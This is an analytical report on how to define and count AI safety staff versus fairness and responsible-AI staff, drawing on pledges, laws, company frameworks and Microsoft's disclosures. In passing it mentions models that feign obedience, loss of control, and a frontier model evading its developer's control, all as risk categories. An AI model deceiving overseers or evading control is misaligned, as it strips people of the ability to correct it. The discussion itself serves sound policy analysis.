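Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a more ambitious argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. People who write about existential risk usually imagine one sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. The philosopher Toby Ord says he means "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's economic, political and military systems until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission does much damage.

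Kasirzadeh's example is a scenario set in 2040, in which deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals control enough household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people who assume they are being watched have started to censor themselves. Society might survive any one of these alone. Kasirzadeh calls the combination "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

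If Kasirzadeh is right, some responsible-AI staff are already helping to prevent an existential catastrophe. The case is strongest for privacy specialists, because leaked data and mass surveillance are central to her scenario. It is weaker for fairness researchers. Kasirzadeh includes discrimination in her general list of AI's social risks, but it has no letter of its own in MISTER, and she says that not all social risks have existential implications. Propagandists do inflame prejudice in the scenario, however.

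Her account of how a collapse happens has four stages, and someone who wanted to apply it to discrimination would need evidence for each:

| Stage | What someone would have to show about discrimination |
|---|---|
| A disturbance begins | AI makes unequal treatment more common, or more uniform, than human decision-makers did |
| The effects spread | The people it harms lose something that other systems depend on, such as income or trust in the courts |
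| The effects amplify one another | The damage feeds on itself instead of fading |
| Society crosses a threshold | Conditions are already so fragile that discrimination affects whether society collapses |

The first two are plausible. A biased manager can keep an applicant out of one firm, but a biased screening model used by 200 firms can keep her out of all of them. If this happened to enough people, some would probably stop trusting employers and the regulators who allowed it. To establish the third, someone would have to follow those effects for years and show that they grew.

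The fourth is the hardest. Kasirzadeh suggests ways to set a threshold, including historical precedent and expert consensus, but leaves setting one to other work. Many societies have practised brutal discrimination for generations without collapsing, which is some evidence against the argument. Silva and Oduro may be right to object to how people define "catastrophe", but their objection doesn't show that discrimination leads to collapse.

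If someone did establish all four stages, fairness researchers would be preventing a very large harm and would belong in the narrow count itself, probably next to economists who study job losses. That would expand the narrow count rather than justify a combined total. Until then, the accumulation argument supports including a few hours of fairness work at most. There is some case for counting an audit of a screening model that hundreds of employers use, but very little for counting a fix to a photo filter that works badly on dark skin, however much the fix matters to the people who use it.

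### A third of the research budget

A combined total is easier to defend when someone has set a combined target. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". It described this as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, although capabilities could still receive twice as much.

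Whether fairness research counts towards the third depends on the version. The 2023 preprint lists five sets of technical problems: oversight and honesty, robustness, interpretability, evaluating risks, and emerging challenges such as models that feign obedience. Fairness isn't among them, so it qualifies only if it falls under "ethical use", which the preprint doesn't define. It probably does, because Bengio and colleagues name discrimination as an already evident harm and say that society must address present and future harms together.

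*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the version of the paper published in *Science* in 2024, removes most of the doubt. It proposes spending the third on "the above R&D challenges" as well as on "AI safety and ethical use", and reducing bias is one of those challenges.

To check whether a company meets this target, you have to add the two kinds of spending together. But the target covers only research money, so it includes a fairness researcher's salary but usually not that of a governance officer in the legal department. It also allows almost any balance between the two fields. A company with a research budget of $900 million could reach its $300 million target by spending $290 million on alignment and $10 million on fairness, or the other way round.

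### OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI made a much narrower promise in July 2023. It pledged to devote 20% of the compute (computing capacity) it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, according to the summary in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). OpenAI called the programme "superalignment" and described it as additional to its existing work on other risks, including bias and discrimination. Neither fairness work nor testing whether a model helps people to make bioweapons could therefore count towards the 20%, so the pledge covered less than a narrow count does.

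The words "to date" also limit such a pledge to the compute a company has at the time. If a company has 100 units when it makes the pledge and 1,000 units three years later, it can keep its word with 20 units, which by then is 2% of its compute.

OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team's compute had never come close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Other OpenAI teams continued to work on alignment, so the company could in principle have used the compute elsewhere, but outsiders would need published accounts to check whether it did.

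### Pledges and proposals in 2026

Promises about safety have since become harder to rely on. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. That is a good reason not to record a promised budget as money spent, even though the pledges weren't about spending.

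Several figures from 2026 measure something different from OpenAI's pledge, though they look like successors to it. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the extra compute used to monitor models more closely as they run. If a job needs 100 units of compute, the monitoring adds about 20, or a sixth of the new total of 120. None of that extra compute is set aside for research on alignment or fairness.

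Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week, so a large training run for either safety or capabilities could have changed it a lot. It includes fairness research only if Anthropic classes that work as safety.

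In October 2026, Anthropic pledged to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if shareholders agreed, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund's subjects include the labour market, with $200 million to study it. Research on jobs is neither catastrophic-risk safety nor responsible-AI work as defined here, so this money shouldn't be counted in either budget or in their total.

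Other 2026 figures are demands or proposals from outside the companies. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for the 25% to be in place by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The percentage comes from nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could require a minimum percentage for safety research, which it describes as studying and managing the risks of the systems a company is building. Read literally, that description includes the risk that a system discriminates.

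Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they use their compute, perhaps every two weeks. In their worked example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 4% to "non-capabilities" research, which does little to make models more capable. Fairness and alignment research could both fall within that 4%. However, Dean and Larsen classify anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Alignment work that makes a model both more honest and more useful could therefore count as capabilities research, while work that measures bias would stay in the 4%. Gan also notes that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

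Even a perfect disclosure of compute would be a poor guide to staffing. The imaginary developer's responsible-AI staff make up 44% of its combined total in FTE, but the ethics reviewers and lawyers among them need little more than laptops, and the whole group might use less than 1% of the developer's compute.

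## Choosing a definition from laws, official codes and company frameworks

Anyone counting safety staff can use one of the definitions of safety that governments and companies have already written. Readers can then look up what counts as safety, but these texts are meant to control what AI systems do, not to classify employees. The two questions that matter for a staff count are whether the definition includes discrimination and whether the text requires a developer to assign staff to the work or disclose how many it has.

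### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. Its safety chapter is *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and NVIDIA aren't listed.

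The chapter deals with "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. It can harm public health, safety, security, society as a whole or fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination.

Signatories must always examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also list other risks a particular model might pose, considering examples that include discrimination and loss of privacy, and decide for themselves which of those are systemic.

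A fairness researcher might find that a new model gives women worse career advice than men. Her company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because much weaker models have the same fault. She could reply that only an advanced model could run recruitment for thousands of employers by itself, and that Samwald and colleagues include "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Both readings are reasonable. Anyone who bases a count on the Code should probably leave her out unless the company has identified discrimination as a systemic risk of its model.

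In March 2025, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights group CDT, objected that the draft left bias and discrimination out of its selected risks, even though the AI Act gives them as examples of risk. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* called the draft's list of optional risks "shockingly broad". A joint letter from civil-society groups, published by CDT (2025), complained that fundamental rights appeared only for information. The final version, published that July, partly met these objections. Signatories must draw on discrimination as an example when they compile their list of risks, but it isn't one of the four risks they must always examine.

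Of the texts discussed here, the Code comes closest to a staffing duty. Signatories' management bodies must oversee the allocation of "human resources", along with money, information and computing capacity, to the people responsible for systemic risk. The resources must be appropriate to the risks. Teams that test models must have adequate staffing and enough time, which the Code suggests means at least 20 business days in most cases. It also describes suitable qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years' experience in a relevant field.

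None of this gives outsiders a number they can check, unlike a pledge to spend a fixed share of a budget. When a company releases a model, it must send the EU's AI Office a report describing the resources it gave its internal testing teams. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office might therefore learn that nine people tested whether a model could help with bioweapons, while a journalist would have to estimate the number.

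Fairness staff may have duties under the Code even if their company never classes discrimination as a systemic risk. Signatories must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. They must report such a breach within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and they also promise to give the reporting process adequate resources. A fairness researcher who spends two weeks of the year investigating such an incident has done about 0.04 FTE of work that the Code requires.

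### California's SB 53

California's definition leaves much less room for argument. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" has to meet two conditions:

- **Size.** A single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- **Cause.** A frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

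Discrimination doesn't meet the second condition, however many people it harms, so a screening model that wrongly rejected a million applicants wouldn't count. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

SB 53 and the EU Code also produce different counts of catastrophic-risk staff. Someone who tests whether a model can manipulate voters works on one of the EU's four mandatory risks, but SB 53's definition doesn't mention manipulation. It is harder to decide whether to count an engineer who stops thieves from copying an unreleased model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they secure such models, which is a fair argument for including the engineer, although many people would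 call the job ordinary computer security.

The law doesn't require any company to employ a particular number of safety staff or disclose how many it has. But a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must describe its "internal governance practices". When it releases a frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

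The law could still affect staff counts, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announced that 36 people protect the public from catastrophic risk, but 16 of them actually worked on fairness, privacy and ethics review, a prosecutor could plausibly call the statement misleading. The case would be much weaker if the company said that 36 people work on "responsible AI and safety", because that statement wouldn't be about catastrophic risk alone.

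### NIST's seven traits

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is broader. It lists seven traits of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and, separately, "fair – with harmful bias managed". The other five cover reliability, security, accountability and transparency, explainability, and privacy.

A fairness researcher therefore belongs in a count of staff who make AI trustworthy, but not automatically in a count of safety staff. NIST defines a safe system, roughly, as one that doesn't endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A hiring model that favours men is unfair, but it doesn't usually endanger anyone's health. The health-care algorithm that too rarely referred Black patients for extra care was both unfair and unsafe, so someone who fixed it would have worked on both fairness and safety.

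This makes NIST's list a good basis for reporting separate figures, but its meaning of "safe" is much broader than catastrophic-risk safety. It covers harms such as a warehouse robot breaking one worker's arm, so a company that used it for its narrow count would include people whose work has nothing to do with weapons or loss of control.

NIST's framework is voluntary. NIST advises organisations to document who is responsible for managing AI risks and to consider the resources needed, but it doesn't set a staffing level or ask organisations to publish theirs.

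### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, begun after the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, is a review of scientific evidence by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The January 2025 edition has a section on bias in its part on malfunctions, between the sections on unreliable systems and loss of control. Someone who used this arrangement to count staff would put fairness researchers and alignment researchers in the same category.

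According to Silva, the 2026 edition also sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but its part on malfunctions has sections only on reliability and loss of control. Bias no longer has its own section. A count based on the report's headings would therefore leave out the fairness researcher in 2026, though her job was the same in both years. The change doesn't mean that the report's writers think bias is harmless or solved, since the new edition concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

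Both editions also discuss effects on the labour market, so anyone who used all the headings to decide which staff to count would have to include economists who study job losses. Neither edition places duties on companies, because the purpose of both is to inform governments.

### What changed in Britain and America in 2025

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

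A count based on that remit would leave out fairness staff. It would still be broader than a count of only catastrophic-risk staff, because preventing models from producing images of child abuse is one of the institute's priorities. The institute has kept the new name. Its priorities impose no staffing requirements on AI developers, but they show what one government expects people in this field to work on.

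In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *WIRED* that NIST had sent new instructions to researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. In the previous version, NIST had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. NIST removed all three and asked the researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

Deleting both "safety" and "fairness" is no reason to count one and exclude the other. The new phrase also complicates searches for the word "bias" in job titles or project descriptions, because the results would now include both people who check whether a model prefers one political party and people who check whether it rejects Black applicants too often. Checking for party preference may count as fairness work if the counter treats political views as a group characteristic.

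In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The recommendation didn't by itself change the 2023 list of seven traits, but anyone who borrows the list should give its version and date.

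These changes make comparisons over time difficult. If a researcher used the 2025 International AI Safety Report to count a company's staff in 2025 and the 2026 edition to count them in 2026, the fairness team could drop out of the count even if no one had left. Using one dated text for both years avoids this problem.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Using developers' frontier safety frameworks to define safety mostly leads to a narrow count. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, describes the frameworks as policies on catastrophic risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve such policies. Silva found that most of the frameworks have no trigger for discrimination.

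This agreement is weaker evidence of what "safety" means than it would be if the texts were independent of one another. Legislators use company frameworks as a point of reference. In SB 53, for example, California's legislature described these frameworks as an existing industry best practice and required large developers to publish one. Agreement between SB 53 and three company frameworks therefore represents fewer than four independent opinions.

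The EU Code could bring discrimination into more of these documents, because signatories need a framework that covers their systemic risks. METR's sample framework for companies that follow the Code, *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), is a small early sign that this may not happen. It includes a review of risks to fundamental rights, but its examples include freedom of expression and not discrimination, although the Code names both. A company that copied the sample without adding to it could easily overlook its fairness staff.

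#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA's framework is one of the two exceptions. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) names four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and "at-scale discrimination". A finding of discrimination doesn't trigger review by an ethics committee, so the link between the two is looser than Silva's summary suggests.

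NVIDIA's staff give each model a score from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it operates. The highest of the three becomes the model's risk score, which determines who has to approve it:

| Risk score | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Engineers document the test results |
| 3 | Engineers also document the safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | Staff complete a detailed risk assessment and the head of the business unit approves |
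| 5 | An independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, approves the detailed assessment |

A frontier model scores 5 because it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities, whether or not anyone has found that it discriminates. That score means a committee must approve the assessment, in which discrimination is one of the hazards to consider.

The products best known for discriminatory results can score much lower. A model that writes lending decisions for a bank would score 2 overall, with 2 for financial services, 2 for text generation and 1 for being a model that people simply query. Engineers would have to record their test results, but no committee would have to approve the model. A face-recognition model would score 4 because it identifies people biometrically. NVIDIA's list of attributes isn't exhaustive, so its staff could presumably score either model higher. They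 can also lower a frontier model from 5 to 4 by testing it for a well-defined use and technically restricting it to that use. The head of the business unit then makes the decision instead of the committee.

Simkin and colleagues also provide a formula for rating each hazard, on a scale from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Suppose engineers rate a model's bias as very frequent (4), permanent (2), gradual in onset (0.5), hard to detect (1) and uniform across cases (1). The result is 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20. If the same harm arrived instantly, speed of onset would score 2 instead of 0.5, and the result would be 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. The formula gives a lower rating to harms that build up slowly, as discrimination often does.

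Someone who counted safety staff using NVIDIA's four hazards would include fairness staff but would struggle to justify including alignment researchers, because loss of control isn't one of the four. NVIDIA also stated in August 2025 that it wasn't developing frontier models, which it defined as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. The framework is therefore weak evidence that NVIDIA's fairness staff were working on frontier models at the time.

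#### Cohere

According to Silva, Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, includes discrimination among the harms of ordinary use. The outline in Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) has five components. The first, risk identification, includes "understanding possible harms in context", and Cohere's staff consider discrimination at this stage, when they look at what could go wrong where a customer uses the model. In the second, risk assessment and mitigation, they apply measures to reduce the risk. The trigger is less definite than NVIDIA's, because the outline has no score or threshold at which discrimination would stop a release. A fairness researcher who tests a recruitment tool for a customer is clearly doing work that the framework covers, but the outline doesn't show how much influence her findings have.

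Cohere (2025) said its framework was "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical problems facing businesses and governments. A count based on this approach would cover roughly the same staff as a responsible-AI count, plus security staff. But Cohere has also signed the EU Code, so it would have to examine loss of control for any model advanced enough to fall under the Code's safety chapter.

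Neither exception is a good definition for comparing companies. NVIDIA's list would leave it unclear whether many alignment researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic count as safety staff, and Cohere's approach would favour companies with many business customers. Each is more useful for checking a claim by the company that wrote it. If NVIDIA counted its fairness staff as safety staff, it could point to a policy that already treats discrimination as a safety hazard. Microsoft would need to explain whether its count covered work under its Frontier Governance Framework or its broader Responsible AI Standard.

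| Text | Fairness staff in or out | Staffing duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Out, unless the company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk | Allocate appropriate staff and describe testing teams' resources to the AI Office; no set number |
| California's SB 53 | Out | None; large developers describe their internal governance |
| NIST's 2023 risk framework | In for "trustworthy"; usually out for "safe" | None; voluntary advice on roles and resources |
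| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | In, under malfunctions | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Out by its headings | None |
| UK AI Security Institute's remit | Out | None for developers |
| NIST's 2025 instructions to partner researchers | Unclear; the terms "AI fairness" and "AI safety" are both gone | None for developers |
| Most frontier safety frameworks | Out | No common duty |
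| NVIDIA's framework | In | Committee approval for models that score 5; no set number of staff |
| Cohere's framework | In | None in its outline |

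## Reading the responsible-AI staff figures of large technology companies

None of the laws and codes discussed so far requires developers to tell the public how many people work on responsible AI, so readers depend on what companies volunteer. Microsoft is a useful case because it published totals in two successive years and said roughly how many of them worked full time. Even so, its figures could represent very different amounts of work.

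### Microsoft's totals in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Microsoft said it had nearly 350 responsible-AI staff, 129 of whom worked on responsible AI full time. The other 220 or so were in departments from engineering to sales and had it as "a core part of their jobs". Both the total and the full-time figure come from *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, a blog post by the head of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

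The 350 is a headcount. Converting it to full-time equivalents (FTE) requires knowing how much time the 221 gave, which the post doesn't reveal:

FTE = 129 + (221 × average share of time)

If they averaged 10% of their time, they added the equivalent of 22 full-time jobs, for a total of about 151. If they averaged half, they added about 110, for a total of about 240. "A core part" suggests more than 10%, or four hours a week, so 151 is probably too low, but companies use phrases like this loosely.

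A year later the company reported 400 people. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024), the increase took place during 2023, and more than half of the larger group worked on responsible AI full time. More than half of 400 is at least 201, which gives the following comparison:

| | Reported in 2023 | Reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 350 | 400 |
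| Full time | 129 | At least 201 |
| Everyone else | 221 | At most 199 |
| FTE if everyone else gives 10% of their time | 151 | At least 221 |
| FTE if everyone else gives 50% of their time | 240 | At least 300 |

Microsoft's headline number rose by 14%, from 350 to 400, while the number of people working on responsible AI full time rose by at least 56%. In the 2023 post, Microsoft had promised to assign more people full time, and the 2024 figures suggest that it did. Anyone who looked only at the headline number would probably have underestimated the growth.

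"Probably" is necessary because nobody outside the company knows whether the part-time staff spent the same share of their time on this work in both years. If they averaged 50% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, the total would have fallen from 240 FTE to as few as 221, despite the 50 extra people. Such a steep drop in their average share of time seems unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out.

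Bloomberg Law reported that the 50 extra people included existing employees as well as new hires. Engineers who took on a small extra duty would have added much less to the FTE total than people who moved into full-time posts.

The article also changed the label. Microsoft had counted people who work on responsible AI, and Bloomberg Law described them as the team that ensures the company's AI products are "safe". That description is fair in ordinary English, but a reader collecting figures on catastrophic-risk safety could easily copy the 400 from the article without noticing that it counts responsible-AI staff.

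### After 2024, a community without a number

The main text of Microsoft's 2025 transparency report has no staff total, but it describes how the company's "Responsible AI community" is organised. The Office of Responsible AI sets the rules and runs oversight. Each division has a corporate vice president who answers for compliance and a "division lead" who runs the day-to-day process. "Champions" in the product teams help colleagues apply the rules.

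That network is only part of the community, which Microsoft says also includes its responsible-AI engineers, its AI Red Team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses), an advisory group of scientists and engineers called Aether, and Microsoft Research. Some Microsoft researchers build tools for discovering new materials, so counting the whole research division would include people whose work has nothing to do with preventing harm. The list of teams is useful for deciding whom to ask about, but it doesn't show whether the 400 has grown or shrunk.

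Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) similarly describes the executive council, division-level leaders and champions in its governance community without giving the number of people at any level. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company's summary, says the community runs the programme "at enterprise scale" but doesn't give its size either.

In the 2026 report, "approximately 400 people" refers to the employees of a data centre in Quincy, Washington, not to the old total for responsible-AI staff. Microsoft expects the data centre's workforce to reach 700 by the end of 2026, so a reader or script searching for the old total could mistakenly record a large expansion in responsible AI.

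Microsoft may have stopped giving a total because the total fell. Or it might have found that the number meant less once the work was spread across every division, or that journalists divided it by the workforce and wrote unflattering articles. The missing total doesn't show whether staffing fell or held steady, so anyone who still uses the figure of 400 should date it to the 2024 report.

The reports contain other counts of people, mostly those who attended training. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on how attackers might exploit AI agents, and 99% of all employees completed a conduct course that includes responsible AI. If "some duty" in responsible AI meant having to follow the company's rules, nearly everyone at Microsoft would qualify. A headcount therefore depends heavily on the smallest duty that qualifies someone to be counted. The only threshold Microsoft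 gave for its 350 is that responsible AI is "a core part of their jobs."

### Why the number of reviews can't replace the number of reviewers

Microsoft now publishes figures for work done. The 2026 report's totals of more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 product reviews look like a decent substitute for a staff count, and some of them can be compared with earlier years:

| Activity | Earlier figure | Later figure |
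|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI cases sent for review before release | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| AI Red Team operations | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 |

The number of release cases nearly doubled, but the number of reviewers may not have, because Microsoft simplified the process over the same period. An employee now answers a few factual questions about a product, and a tool picks out the requirements that apply. If this cut the average case from ten hours of expert time to five, total reviewing time would have fallen slightly, from 13,000 hours for 1,300 cases to 12,500 hours for 2,500. The hours per case are invented because Microsoft doesn't publish the time a case takes.

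Cases also vary greatly in how much work they involve, though each would count as one. Microsoft says that many release cases in 2024 came from product teams replacing the model underneath an existing application, which might be quick to check. The safeguards for a radiology tool that drafts the conclusions of a scan report went through a private trial with more than 100 radiologists and 40,000 reports.

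Outside organizations do some of the work. Microsoft hired or partnered with ten firms for general red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that have specialist knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their tests add to Microsoft's output but not to its staff count. When a product team tests its own chatbot before asking for a review, its hours of responsible-AI work appear in the activity figures only as part of a single case.

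A rise in activity can even be a sign of strain. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019, 450 of them in the latest year. The other 1,450 or so came over about six years, an average of roughly 240 a year, so the latest year's caseload was nearly twice the earlier average. Unless the team grew as fast as the caseload, each case now gets less attention.

The activity figures would be much more informative with a staff figure. Ten full-time reviewers handling 450 cases a year would have about five working days for each case, while fifty would have about five weeks. Five days might be enough for a customer-service assistant but would be alarming for a system that helps decide who gets medical treatment.

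### Catastrophic-risk work inside the responsible-AI programme

Most of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews concern harms from products in use. Staff open a review when a system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. In the year to June 2026, nearly 30% of the cases, or about 135, were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. About 28 of these were in healthcare and life sciences, and about 13 were in financial services. The people who review Sensitive Uses cases belong in a responsible-AI count under almost any definition.

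Other people in the same programme work partly on catastrophic risk, because they write or apply the Responsible AI Standard's requirements for frontier models. These requirements are in line with Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft drew up the framework after it and fifteen other organisations made voluntary safety commitments in May 2024, and published it in February 2025.

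In early 2026 Microsoft revised the framework to explain how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company states that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", so at least some of this work was probably already going on. The revision shows that someone at Microsoft works on loss of control, but not when its responsible-AI staff took it on or how many people work on it.

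The testing teams most clearly do both safety and fairness work. The AI Red Team and the developers of Phi-3, a family of small language models, covered hate speech, sexual content and cybersecurity when they looked for weaknesses in the models. Microsoft also did fairness work on the later Phi-4 model that takes speech as input, comparing its transcription accuracy across genders and age groups and finding very small differences. Staff have recently added tests of a model's capabilities in biology research to the company's internal testing platform, alongside tests of how fairly the model represents people.

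How testers divide their time between the two kinds of work also depends on what the company is about to release. For its MAI-Image models, which produce pictures, Microsoft concentrated on violence, nudity and child safety. For MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, it lists harmful content, the risks of AI agents and cyber misuse. A tester who moved from the image models to the reasoning model would do more catastrophic-risk work without changing jobs or teams.

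"Frontier" doesn't always mean catastrophic-risk work, though. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI launched an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to examine "frontier AI capabilities", such as memory and agents that operate a computer. A chatbot's memory is mainly a privacy problem. An agent that operates a computer might delete somebody's files or, if it is capable enough, help with a serious cyberattack, so the people who assess it may or may not be working on catastrophic risk.

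A narrow count should therefore include some but not all of the work done by Microsoft's 400, though nobody outside the company can say how much. If the total was 300 FTE and 5% of the time went to catastrophic risk, the contribution was 15 FTE; if 20% did, it was 60. Dividing the hours properly requires evidence about particular roles.

### The Center for AI Policy's critique

Two days after Microsoft announced the 400, a US advocacy group that wanted stricter rules for advanced AI published a short and sceptical analysis. The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) makes roughly this argument:

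1. Microsoft has 400 responsible-AI staff, nearly half of them part time, so "let's say" they amount to 300 full-time positions.
2. Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, according to the data firm glass.ai, and presumably has more now.
3. So at most 4% of its AI workforce works on responsible AI.
4. Much of what the 4% do is ordinary product research or help for scientists.
5. Microsoft's report contains none of the words one would expect from people working on extreme risks.

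Therefore Microsoft should say who is working on extreme risks and what they are doing.

The 300 is an assumption, as "let's say" makes clear. It is a reasonable guess, and would be correct if exactly half of the 400 worked full time and the rest averaged half time. But "more than half" could also mean 201 people or 350. If 201 worked full time and the rest worked 10% of full-time hours, the total would be 221 FTE, or 3.1% of 7,133. If nearly everyone worked nearly full time, the total would approach 400, or 5.6%, so "at most" is too strong. The Center for AI Policy allowed for growth in the AI workforce, which would lower the percentage, but not for the possibility that 300 was too low.

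The denominator, 7,133, is also an uncertain outside estimate from March 2023, while the 400 includes people who joined or took on the work later that year. More importantly, Microsoft's responsible-AI staff include people in policy and sales, and it isn't clear that glass.ai would class a lawyer or a salesperson as an AI employee. If it wouldn't, the 4% includes people in the numerator who are missing from the denominator.

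None of these corrections makes the percentage large. Even at 5.6%, there would be about 17 other AI employees for every person working on responsible AI. An estimate of around 3% to 6%, if the glass.ai figure is about right, would have been more defensible and nearly as unflattering to the companies.

The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. The Center for AI Policy quotes a line about "accelerating scientific discovery in natural sciences" as an example of non-safety work, and attributes that work to the responsible-AI team. In the 2025 report, Microsoft uses the same words for one of three goals of a programme that gives outside academics access to AI models. If they meant the same in 2024, most of the chemists and biologists involved weren't Microsoft employees and so weren't among the 400.

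The critique also claims that a "large portion" of the team does basic quality control, and supports this with three research projects. One was a prototype that helps Excel users check code written by AI. It could fairly count as responsible AI, since a person who can't tell when the code is wrong may rely on it anyway. Another project, which looked at when code suggestions are most useful to programmers, does sound like market research. But three projects chosen from a report can't show what portion of 400 people do quality control.

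For the last step, the Center for AI Policy searched Microsoft's 40-page report for "disaster", "catastrophe", "extreme", "weapon", "damage", "danger", "virus" and "nuclear" and found none of them. "Hack" appeared once, in a reference to a hackathon. This is decent evidence that Microsoft didn't discuss extreme risks much there. The company hadn't yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, which would have been the natural place to discuss them.

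A word search is much worse evidence about staff, because companies often describe grave dangers in bland language. The sentence in the 2025 report about threats to national security and "at-scale public safety risks" contains none of the eight words, so the search would miss one of the report's clearest descriptions of catastrophic-risk work.

Search matches can also be misleading. The 2026 report contains both "nuclear" and "weapons", but "nuclear" appears in a list of subjects that people raised when reporting problems to Microsoft's security centre, and "weapons" describes an area of expertise of the outside firms and government institutes. Somebody who repeated the 2024 search might conclude that Microsoft had started to employ people on these risks, although both passages are largely about the work of outsiders.

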